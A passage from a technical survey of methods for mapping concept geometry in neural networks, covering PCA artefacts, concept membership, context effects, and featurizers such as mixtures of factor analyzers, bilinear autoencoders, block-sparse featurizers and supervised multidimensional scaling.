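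The steering result is the stronger evidence, because near-right angles arise by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions among 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), used more than 900 concepts to represent categories such as animals as polytopes (flat-sided solids) and relate hierarchies to right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found the same right angles for random concepts and even for opposite ones, and attributed them to whitening in a high-dimensional space. It also found that random categories form the same polytopes and that untrained output vectors have the same geometry.

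Even the exceptions in the first study may result partly from how the differences between vectors are calculated. If the vectors a, b and c have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, b − a and c − b have a cosine of −0.5 only because they share b. Several of the 27 concepts share words in this way, for example verb-to-"-ing" and "-ing"-to-past-tense.

Whitening may help because the particular directions in Cov(γ) carry meaning, or only because it damps the directions of greatest variation. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested this by carrying concepts from one language to another in 17 models, whitening the vectors once with the true directions and once with random directions that had the same variances. The true version beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the random version in 51.0%. Since neither improved on a plain rotation, the task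 may have been poorly suited to detecting a benefit. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) does report a benefit from whitening, without which an SAE trained on output vectors found no meaningful features. That experiment did not try random directions, so damping could explain the result.

Even if the principle is right, it leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 without a reason to prefer that choice. They also define the inner product only for the output step, whereas the rings and curves that researchers want to map lie in middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an alternative inner product on the activation vectors themselves, but it places the basic units at right angles by definition, so researchers cannot use it to discover how those units are arranged.

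### Dimension and shape

The curve for a token's position in a line of text has an intrinsic dimension of one, since one number locates each point, and an ambient dimension of about six, the number of directions the curve spans. Someone who knew only the ambient dimension would look for six properties, and someone who knew only the intrinsic dimension might look for a straight line. The structure also depends on the scale at which it is examined. Close up, the weekday ring is seven clusters, and the scatter within each cluster is unrelated to the ring.

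Researchers often draw such shapes with principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the vectors along their directions of greatest variation. A plot of the first two components can suggest a second property where the data have only one. Suppose a layer has six units and stores five temperatures, from freezing to hot, by activating two neighbouring units for each:

| Temperature | Activation vector | Position in the PCA plot |
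|---|---|---|
| Freezing | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.87, 0.71) |
| Cold | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.87, −0.20) |
| Mild | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, −1.02) |
| Warm | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (−0.87, −0.20) |
| Hot | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (−0.87, 0.71) |

The plot shows an upside-down arch. Temperature alone determines every vector, yet the plot's second axis accounts for a third of all the variation and seems to represent extremeness, with freezing and hot at one end and mild at the other. The arch appears because each temperature shares a unit only with its neighbours, so the path keeps turning into new directions, which a flat plot can show only as a bend. The plot also distorts distances. Freezing, mild and hot are all exactly 2 apart in the layer, but in the plot freezing is 1.73 from hot and 1.93 from mild. With a little noise, a reader could mistake the arch for most of a ring.

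Longer sequences add components with more and more waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these as phantom oscillations, which PCA can produce from data that do not oscillate. They can result from noise, small shifts between observations, or smoothness over time or space. A wave in a component is therefore poor evidence that a concept is periodic. To tell an arch from a ring, one has to check in the full space whether the two ends are neighbours.

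### Membership

A method needs a way to mark a vector as belonging to none of the concepts on the map. Without one, a tool that assigns every vector to the nearest of the seven weekdays will assign a weekday even to a sentence about soup. Thresholding an atom's activation at zero does not solve this, because an atom along Monday's direction is also active for Tuesday and Sunday.

For some concepts, the model's own output provides a graded boundary. Park and colleagues prove that if a male–female direction g exists among the output vectors, then for a text vector λ,

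log-odds of "queen" over "king" = α(λ · g)

When the right-hand side is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either word. At 2 it chooses "queen" with a probability of 88%, and at 4 with 98%. The boundary is a flat surface, and membership rises smoothly on one side of it. But α depends on the pair of words. A text that scores 88% for one pair would score 98% for another whose α is twice as large, so even here a vector has no single degree of membership.

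A vector halfway between two concepts can also mean different things. A vector halfway between blue and green might represent teal, a colour in its own right. One halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent uncertainty about which day the text means, or it might never occur in practice. Position alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to look at which texts, if any, produce the vector and what the model does with it.

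Concepts that overlap need different treatment from concepts that compete. Colour words compete, so their degrees of membership add up to 1. If the same rule applied to fur and paws, a picture of a cat would count as half fur and half paws, even though it shows both.

### Context

A language model computes different vectors for the same word in different texts. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the geometry of these vectors changes as a text gets longer. They placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid and gave Gemma 2 27B long sequences of words produced by moving randomly between neighbouring squares. After enough steps, the model favoured words from neighbouring squares, so it had picked up an arrangement that existed only in that text.

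Hosseini and colleagues traced each sequence's path from one token's activation vector to the next and measured the angle at every turn. In the middle layers, short test walks followed straighter paths late in a long sequence than early in it. Across five context lengths, straightness had a 0.99 correlation with the scores the model gave to neighbouring words. Paths through natural text also straightened in the middle layers, and shuffling the words reduced the effect.

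Straightening did not accompany every kind of learning from context. In lists of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the model's path became straighter with each example over the formatting between question and answer, but not over the answers. In riddles, the path over the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks, though they tested only one family of models and did not intervene on the paths.

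These measurements show that geometry measured in one kind of text cannot be assumed to hold in another. They concern the route through a sequence, so they do not show whether "apple" moved closer to "car" because the two words were neighbours on the grid. Averaging over texts can hide differences in geometry between them. Suppose that Monday is at (1, 0) in half of all texts, and that in the other half the whole ring of days is turned by 180 degrees, which puts Monday at (−1, 0). Every text then contains a perfect ring, but the average position of each day is (0, 0), so the averaged map shows no ring.

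One fixed map is possible in a limited sense, because the weights stay the same while the model runs and one could in principle chart every vector that any text produces. The vectors for Monday would form a cloud on that chart, and their distance from Tuesday would be a range of values. Replacing the cloud with a point is reasonable if the cloud is small compared with the gaps between concepts. Gupta and colleagues' weekday vectors meet this condition, but only after the effect of the preceding words is subtracted. A map like theirs describes what remains stable across contexts. The words on the grid had a new arrangement in each text, so one would need a separate map for each text or a map with the context as an extra variable.

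### Coverage and concepts without names

Even a method that needs no list of concepts can miss some, because it needs a criterion for what counts as important. PCA uses variance. A concept that shifts one coordinate up or down by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the variance, so in a layer with a total variance of 1, a map could keep 95% of the variance and drop the concept entirely, even if the next layer multiplies that coordinate by 50. This may be a real risk, since Acharya and colleagues found that in 13 of 17 models, concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions did. However, they measured variance among the output vectors, so the finding applies only indirectly to PCA on activation vectors.

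A concept may also be spread over several layers, in which case a map of one layer might show only part of it. In a transfer-learning experiment that Räz cites, keeping only some of a series of consecutive layers fixed gave worse results than keeping all of them fixed. This suggests that the layers had come to depend on one another during training. Researchers can check how much of a network's predictive information a set of concepts retains, but concepts that retain much of it may still be unintelligible.

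Räz expects some of what a network represents to have no human name, but he restricts his discussion to concepts that people can grasp. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People could already name length and variety. The examples show that a new word can control a model, which is easier than teaching people a concept they lack.

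A map might help with such a concept, because a reader can locate it relative to others. Distances alone don't determine the labels. One can rotate the ring of weekdays to any of seven positions and flip it over, so 14 labellings fit the distances equally well. But once someone has identified Monday and Tuesday, only one labelling fits, which fixes the other five days. Similarly, a reader might understand an unnamed region from its named neighbours, the inputs that fall inside it, and the order in which those inputs vary. This would not remove Quine's indeterminacy, since several interpretations might still fit the same neighbours. If everything around the region were also unnamed, a reader could use the map to predict what the network will do without understanding the concepts on it.

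A concept's position also doesn't determine how it relates to others. "Dog" may be close to "animal" because every dog is an animal, and close to "lead" because the two words often occur together. A map that shows only distances would show both relations the same way.

### The requirements

Anyone who proposes a method for mapping a conceptual space should therefore:

1. state the point in the network where the vectors were read and the distance used, and say which conclusions would survive a change of coordinates that leaves the computation the same;
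2. report intrinsic and ambient dimension separately, and check any shape in the full space before interpreting the axes of a plot;
3. give a rule for when a vector belongs to a concept, allowing for degrees, overlaps and vectors that belong to none;
4. name the range of texts or other inputs that the map covers, and show how far each concept moves within it;
5. look for concepts that nobody listed, including ones without a human name, and say what the map leaves out;
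6. distinguish the relations between concepts, such as inclusion, exclusion, order and mere association.

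## Methods that look for subspaces and regions without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn only directions. To find a ring or a region that nobody has listed in advance, researchers need a *featurizer* (a procedure that splits activation vectors into parts meant to be interpretable) whose parts are larger than single directions. Several appeared in 2026, using regions, quadratic formulas or small subspaces as their parts. Each choice is a guess about how a layer arranges its concepts.

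### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from evidence that activation vectors cluster by meaning and vary in only a few ways within each cluster. They model a layer with a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. It assumes that every activation vector comes from one of K regions, and that a vector from region k has the form

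x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are the region's own directions, and z lists how far the vector lies along each of them. The values in z follow a bell curve, and the noise is independent for each unit. A region is therefore a cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in the others. The probability that a vector belongs to region k is

R_k(x) = π_k · p(x|k) / (sum of the same product over all regions)

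where π_k is how common the region is and p(x|k) is how well it fits the vector.

Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 3), and both have a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (4, 0) is closer to the second centre, at a distance of 3 rather than 4. But the formula gives it a 98% probability of belonging to the first region, because it lies along that region's long axis.

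Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They placed the initial centres with k-means, then adjusted the centres, directions and noise to make 100 million activation vectors as probable as possible.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each region from 25 passages that fitted it well, after checking its labels against those of graduate students. Narrow regions cover a single word such as "in" or "National", and broad ones cover a theme such as films or emotions. The directions within the film region separate genres, while those within the "National" region separate the contexts in which the word appears. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became increasingly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000.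 The researchers suggest that Gemma groups vectors mainly by word and Llama mainly by meaning. They also compared the method with SAEs and were unable to interpret an average of 75% of the active SAE features directly from the context.

Neighbouring regions tend to have related meanings, and a large concept such as emotions spans several of them. This resembles shattering, where an SAE uses separate atoms for separate parts of a manifold, except that each region here has its own directions. Someone still has to decide which regions make up a concept.

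MFA meets the requirement about distance better than most methods. Stretching one unit's axis fivefold stretches the best-fitting centres, directions and noise with it, and every vector keeps the same probabilities. Only the k-means starting positions and the distances between centres change. MFA has more difficulty with the requirement about dimension, because the number of directions per region, ten, is set in advance rather than measured.

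MFA's main weakness is that it models each vector as drawn from a single region. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) contrast this in *Structuring Sparsity* with the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which a vector is a sum of points from several manifolds. Suppose texts about cold weather lie near (1, 0), texts about Monday near (0, 1), and a text about a cold Monday at (1, 1). Each region can reconstruct only its own part of that last vector, and because the membership probabilities add up to 1, an even blend gives (0.5, 0.5). A third region for cold Mondays would fix the reconstruction but hide that two concepts are present.

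The probabilities measure uncertainty about which region a vector comes from, so they cannot represent overlap. They also add up to 1 for a sentence that fits no region, though a researcher could flag vectors that are improbable under every region.

### Formulas that multiply units together

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep the idea of a dictionary but replace each direction with a quadratic formula. An SAE computes a weighted sum of the units' activations. A *bilinear autoencoder* first multiplies the activations in pairs and then computes a weighted sum of the products. The simplest quadratic latent is the square of a projection, (w · x)². A composite latent combines several squares:

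z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The directions v are at right angles to each other, and the weights λ can be positive or negative.

Squares can describe shapes that a single direction cannot. The hue ring, for example, stores a hue θ at (cos θ, sin θ). The latent x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for every hue, so it responds to the whole ring. The latent x₁² − x₂² equals cos 2θ, which is 1 for red and green and −1 for yellow and blue. The points where a composite latent has a given fixed value form an ellipse or ellipsoid if the weights are all positive, and a hyperbola or hyperboloid if some are negative. For a single square, they form two parallel planes.

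The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the table of all products of two activations instead of the activation vector. For the vector (2, 1, 3), the table has nine entries, including 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6. For a layer with a thousand units, it would have a million entries, so Dooms and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error without writing the table out. The decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weights.

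A penalty encourages each latent to respond to few inputs. For a latent with readings z₁ to z_n on n inputs and a learned offset b, it is

(sum of |z_i − b| / √(sum of (z_i − b)²) − 1) / (√n − 1)

This is 0 if only one reading differs from b and 1 if all readings are equally far from it. With four inputs and b = 0, the readings (1, 0, 0, 0) give 0 and the readings (1, 1, 1, 1) give 1. Doubling every reading leaves this value unchanged, so the autoencoder cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the readings.

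Researchers can read the directions v and the weights λ from the trained autoencoder without running any text through it. They can also combine latents by adding their weights, since the sum of two quadratic formulas is also quadratic.

Reversing the sign of every activation leaves all the products unchanged, so no latent can distinguish a vector from its opposite. If a layer contained only the hue ring, red and green would have identical readings on every latent. A real layer contains other things, and products with these can distinguish the two. For example, if a third unit is always 1, the product x₁x₃ is 1 for red and −1 for green. But a latent that uses only the plane of the ring still can't distinguish them.

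Dooms and colleagues also argue that squared latents are naturally selective. For random vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of one half, they estimate that a squared latent is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as likely to respond as a linear one. The comparison is uneven because a square exceeds one half only if the projection exceeds 0.71 in absolute value. With equivalent thresholds, the squared latent would respond twice as often, because it responds to projections of either sign.

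Their real-model examples come from Alibaba's language model Qwen 3.5. For each latent, they projected activation vectors onto its three main directions and plotted them. One latent responds to years, and its points lie in several flat subspaces laid over each other. Another responds to words connected with the United States but not to other places, and its points form clusters of related meaning spread across all three dimensions. A third has positive readings for "for instance" and "for example" and negative readings for "for" in other contexts.

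Dooms and colleagues picked these three examples by hand. They report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models and that composite latents reduce reconstruction error. When they varied the assumptions about shape, the autoencoders learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspaces, so the subspaces are a better basis for a map than the individual latents.

A latent's value is a single number, so it does not show where a vector lies within the concept. One has to look at the plotted points to see that, but any other concept that overlaps the same three directions also affects their positions.

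### Blocks of directions

The latent x₁² + x₂², which responds equally to every hue, is the squared length of the vector's projection onto the plane of the ring. Fel and colleagues built a family of methods around this length, or *norm*. A *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) has a dictionary of blocks, each containing a few directions that span a small subspace. It reconstructs an activation vector as

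x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

where D₁ contains the directions of block 1 and z₁ is a short list of coordinates along them. Only a few blocks are active for any input, but an active block can use all of its coordinates freely.

The table compares the norm with the penalty of an ordinary SAE, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients. The block's two directions are the axes of the hue ring.

| Colour | Coordinates | Norm | Sum of sizes |
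|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Yellow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Orange, half as strong | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The sum penalises orange more than red only because red happens to lie on an axis. The norm depends on how strongly colour is present and not on the hue, which the coordinates show.

Fel and colleagues justify the norm in two ways. The first is that the axes of a block are arbitrary. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the coordinates of orange to (1, 0) and those of red to (0.71, −0.71), but the reconstruction stays the same. Any measure of presence should also stay the same under such a rotation, and only the norm and quantities calculated from it do.

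The second is a probability argument. Assume that a block is usually absent and that, when it is present, every position within a certain radius is equally likely. The most probable set of coordinates is then the one that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

The price λ is the same wherever the vector lies within a block. An SAE pays for every additional direction instead, which encourages shattering.

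The separation is perfect only for shapes whose points are all the same distance from the origin. If a block stored temperature on a line from −1 for freezing to 1 for hot, mild weather would have a norm near 0 and look as if no temperature were present.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. In the formulas below, W and b are learned, and top-k keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.

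| Variant | Coordinates | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | top-k(xW + b) | Separate weights for encoding and decoding |
| Grassmannian | top-k(γxDᵀ) | Directions within a block are perpendicular, and the decoder's directions also serve as the encoder, apart from one scaling factor γ |
| Group lasso | shrink(xW + b) | Every norm shrinks by a threshold θ, and blocks below θ become zero |

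With a threshold of 1, for example, shrinking turns the coordinates (3, 4) into (2.4, 3.2). The norm falls from 5 to 4, but the direction within the block is unchanged. A block at (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5, below the threshold, so it becomes (0, 0). The group lasso variant also has a training penalty proportional to the sum of the block norms.

In all three variants the coordinates can be negative. Francel's SMIXAE (2026), a featurizer for language models, also has multidimensional units, but its rectifier prevents negative coordinates. Fel and colleagues explain that this restricts each unit to a cone instead of a whole subspace. A unit with two coordinates therefore cannot cover the hue ring, just as two SAE atoms cannot. SMIXAE recovered known shapes in synthetic data better when it allowed negative values and selected units by their norm, as BSFs do.

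### One curve behind the curve detectors

Fel and colleagues first applied BSFs to InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020, researchers had found neurons in this model that respond to curves of particular orientations. These neurons cover the orientations coarsely, and SAE atoms later filled most of the gaps between them. A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole family as one connected shape.

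To examine the shape, Fel and colleagues showed the network synthetic curves at every angle θ from 0 to 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution to the reconstruction. They separated this contribution into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first wave indicates which way a curve faces. The second has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons respond to both orientations. With a test signal that contained only the first wave and a matching amount of noise, each of the next three waves accounted for 0.04%, so the block itself does not create them.

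The orientation manifold is therefore a closed loop with ripples, much like the curve for character positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but its first three waves span six directions, two each.

This complicates the finding that concepts typically have two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and calculated the *stable rank* of each block, which is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even in blocks with 16 directions. But the stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction. For the orientation block, it is about 3.4 if each wave divides its variance evenly between its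 two directions.

Another measure, *effective rank*, gives more weight to weak directions. It was about ten in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants with 16 directions per block, or roughly two thirds of those available, and under three in the group lasso variant. "Two to four" is therefore the number of directions that account for most of the variation, not the number a concept needs in full. None of these measures gives the intrinsic dimension, because even a perfect circle, which is one-dimensional, has a rank of two.

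### Lighting and shadow

In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that represent physical conditions instead of objects. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around and above them, and ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution followed the lighting. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models, so they represent the lighting and not any particular shape.

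The norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. The norm here measures the concept's value as well as marking its presence, so a dimly lit object and a weak response to lighting would have similar norms. The coordinates within the block also order the degrees of illumination, so the information in the norm and the coordinates overlaps.

Other blocks represent visual themes that vary gradually. One extends from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and others cover animal fur, boats, cords and bedding. Fel and colleagues use a block's norm to show where in an image it is active. They then apply principal component analysis to the block's contributions and display the first three components as red, green and blue. In a picture of a rabbit, a face block shows the nose and the eyes in different colours. The closest SAE atom captures only one axis of such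 a block. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a pretzel block changed the pretzel in the picture.

BSFs come closer than SAEs to a conceptual space in Gärdenfors's sense, since each block resembles a domain with a few dimensions and has a graded measure of membership. Several blocks can be active at once, which allows for overlap. In two of the variants, however, a vector always activates k blocks, even if it fits none of them well. The blocks also form an unordered list, and nothing in the training relates a block for cauliflower to one for foliage.

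The selection also depends on the coordinates. Stretching one unit's axis changes the norms of the blocks that use it, so different blocks may be selected even though the network computes the same output. Fel and colleagues also suspect that BSFs would fit poorly if applied directly to language or video, because concepts there may have a temporal or hierarchical structure that separate blocks do not capture.

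### Concepts that split across blocks

Training may split a concept between blocks even when one block has room for all of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian variant on synthetic data with 128 known features. The settings were favourable, because each block had enough directions for the largest feature and the number of active blocks matched the number of features in each vector. Some features still split, almost always between two blocks. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. Each feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds, so none was impossible to capture whole.

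The two blocks usually represent complementary directions of the feature, not different parts of it. For example, the points of a helix are (cos θ, sin θ, θ). If one block learns the first two coordinates and the other learns the third, the first block shows a ring. Points one full turn apart on the helix then coincide on the map, although they are far apart in the layer.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time. Their subspaces became more alike for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. By then, each block captured variation that the other missed, so nothing in training favoured removing either. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand the process. The two blocks reconstruct the feature best when both are active, but the limit on active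 blocks discourages this.

Their partial remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, goes through the blocks from largest to smallest norm and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already accepted. The accepted block then has to reconstruct the feature without the skipped one. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large enough, the block that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds in the synthetic data from 77% to 90%.

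Blocks of different sizes worked less well. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so most of the selected blocks were large, and linear features ended up in three-dimensional blocks. Adjusting the norms for size caused the opposite problem. Blocks of equal size also have a drawback, because up to three unrelated linear features sometimes shared one block.

Splitting also occurs in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs with three directions per block on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found dedicated blocks for colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape in synthetic images. But most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect on a chosen set of features. The search for lighting in DINOv3 could have missed this, because ranking blocks one at a time does not show how a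 concept is divided among them.

### Adding object labels

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) start from the splitting of concepts. They keep the vanilla BSF but use labelled objects to influence what its groups of directions learn. The labels are masks that mark which pixels belong to each object in an image. The method therefore needs labels, but only during training.

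Training has three steps. For each category, such as baseball gloves, Chang and Krutsylo collect the image patches that are at least half covered by the object. The strongest directions in those patches become the starting directions of one group. Next, the featurizer trains on reconstruction alone, so that the groups adapt to the whole range of activation vectors. Finally, it minimises

reconstruction error + λ_C · contrast loss + λ_D · detection loss

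The contrast loss takes the average difference between an object and its surroundings and measures how much of it one chosen group fails to reconstruct. If the difference is (3, 4) and the group contributes (3, 0), the unexplained part is (0, 4), and the loss is 16/25, or 0.64. The detection loss rewards a group for having a large norm on patches that show the object and a small one elsewhere. A separate procedure adjusts the two weights λ during training.

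Chang and Krutsylo trained the method on DINOv3 activations from 2,000 photographs, with 75 object categories and 75 groups. To measure coherence, they arranged the six images each group responded to most strongly into three pairs. GPT-6.1 Sol then judged whether the marked parts of each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or a material, without being told which method had produced the group. Guided groups scored 93.4%, compared with 83.4% for SLiCS (another method that uses labels) and 67.9% for a vanilla BSF with the same two object losses. A second language model also ranked the guided groups first.

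The guided groups and the vanilla BSF both had the object losses, so the gap of about 25 points between them comes from the starting directions and the adjustment of the weights. Chang and Krutsylo attribute more of the gap to the starting directions, which agrees with the finding that concepts begin to split among blocks early in training. But the score covers only each group's strongest responses, and it favours the kind of meaning that object labels supply.

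Chang and Krutsylo also withheld the labels for about half of the categories during training, then used separate labelled images to choose the best group for each withheld category. The chosen group detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for the vanilla BSF with object losses, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. So guidance on some objects helps to concentrate the responses to others, though the gain for those is much smaller. The withheld objects could still appear, unlabelled, in the training images.

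The main drawback is that someone has to provide the masks. There is also a trade-off between object alignment and accurate reconstruction. The additional classifiers have only 150 parameters for 75 categories, and training on a second set of photographs was faster than with the two other label-based methods Chang and Krutsylo tried.

The method may also miss concepts that nobody listed. Masks for gloves and dogs don't directly guide it towards lighting, shadow or a pattern without a human name. Some groups may still learn such things, because the reconstruction error covers every patch, but 75 groups leave little room for them. By comparison, Fel and colleagues' dictionaries for DINOv3 had between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks.

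### The methods side by side

The featurizers for regions and quadratic formulas were tested on language models, and those for blocks on vision models, so their results in real networks cannot be compared directly. Each produces a list of units, some with rich internal geometry, but none identifies whether one unit includes another, excludes it or is merely associated with it.

| Method | Unit | Labels in training | Models tried | Main limit |
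|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Region with a centre and ten directions | None | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Draws each vector from one region, so it cannot separate concepts that add up |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic formula over a few directions | None | Qwen 3.5 | Cannot distinguish a vector from its opposite, and one reading gives no position |
| SMIXAE | Unit with several non-negative coordinates | None | Language models | Each unit covers only a cone within its subspace |
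| Block-sparse featurizer | Block of directions, selected by its norm | None | InceptionV1, DINOv3, CLIP, SDXL | Concepts split across blocks, and all blocks have the same size |
| Guided group featurizer | Block of directions linked to an object category | Object masks | DINOv3 | Needs masks and favours the labelled kinds of concept |

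## Methods that start from a proposed shape or from human ratings

Block-sparse featurizers and related methods find subspaces, and someone then has to recognise a ring or a sphere in them. Researchers can also start with a proposed shape or human ratings and measure how closely a layer matches. This requires labelled inputs, but it gives each proposal a score, so researchers can compare how well a ring and a line fit.

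### Fitting a proposed shape

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test shapes in this way. Suppose a set of prompts mentions dates. Each date has a label y, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December, and the proposed shape determines how far apart any two dates should be. If δ is the difference between two labels, four of the seven shapes in the study give these distances:

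| Proposed shape | Distance d | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| Separate clusters | 1 for any two different labels | 1 | 1 |

Only on the circle is December closer to January than July is.

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) then looks for a matrix W that projects the activation vectors x into a few dimensions, usually three, and reproduces these distances. It minimises

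sum over all pairs of (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)²

To score the result, Tiblias and colleagues project vectors that they did not use for fitting and calculate the *stress*:

S = sum of (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖ − d(y_i, y_j))² / sum of d(y_i, y_j)²

A perfect match has a stress of 0. If every projected distance is 10% too long, the stress is 0.01. Repeating the calculation for each shape shows which one fits best.

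### Rings, lines and clusters of time

The prompts describe three people, each with a date, time or duration, and end with a cue such as "The oldest is". Tiblias and colleagues ran them through eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| What the answer depends on | Shape that fitted best most often | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 of 8 |
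| Duration | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Date of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 of 8 |
| Season | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
| Cold or warm month | Clusters | 4 of 8 |

On a logarithmic line, a day is about as far from a week as a month is from a few months. Tiblias and colleagues warn that their logarithmic result may be an artefact, because the durations in their prompts were also spaced logarithmically. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder in all three models.

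The shape also depends on the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the representations of dates form a ring at the words that state them. At the end of the prompt, the ring remains if the question asks who is oldest, but clusters replace it if it asks who was born in summer. A map of how this model represents dates would therefore have to specify the question and the position in the text.

Tiblias and colleagues report that different shapes often have similar scores, and they resampled the data 500 times to establish a winner. Resampling can show that a difference is consistent, even if it is small. They suspect that models may hold several valid arrangements of the same concept at once.

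They also added noise to the subspace that SMDS found for dates in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in that subspace, but the experiment is not evidence for the circle over other shapes, because noise would destroy the information in any of them.

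Across tasks, a better fit went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.56), though only in the three Llama models that performed above chance. The type of question may partly explain this correlation, because questions that produced clusters tended to have both better fits and higher accuracy.

### How much freedom the projection has

The matrix W can undo any stretch of a layer's axes. The score therefore depends little on the choice of distance in the layer, but it also does not measure how far apart the dates are there. For example, dates arranged in an ellipse fit the circular hypothesis as well as dates arranged in a circle.

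With few categories, there is even more freedom in choosing the projection. Suppose a layer stores each of the four seasons on its own axis, with winter at (1, 0, 0, 0), spring at (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. All four are equally far apart, so the layer doesn't encode an order of seasons. But a matrix with the rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) projects them to (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which form a perfect ring. A different matrix gives an equally perfect ring with spring and summer swapped.

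Leaving one season out of the fitting reveals this problem, because W then has no information about where to put that season. Testing on new prompts does not, because new prompts about winter land where the old ones did. Tiblias and colleagues ruled out a fit to noise by showing that randomised labels fitted far worse than the real ones. That control would reveal the problem with the seasons only if all prompts about a season got the same wrong label. Hundreds of dates are a harder test than four seasons, because W could fit them as freely only if the layer had a separate direction for nearly every date.

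The paper's later title describes the method more accurately than its first. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) called the first version *Shape Happens*, with the subtitle "Automatic Feature Manifold Discovery". "Automatic" meant that the computer tried every shape on the researchers' list. The 2026 version uses the same loss, stress formula and seven distances, but its title refers to hypothesis-driven analysis, and its discussion states that the method tests candidate shapes and does not discover new ones.

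### Reading out a whole function

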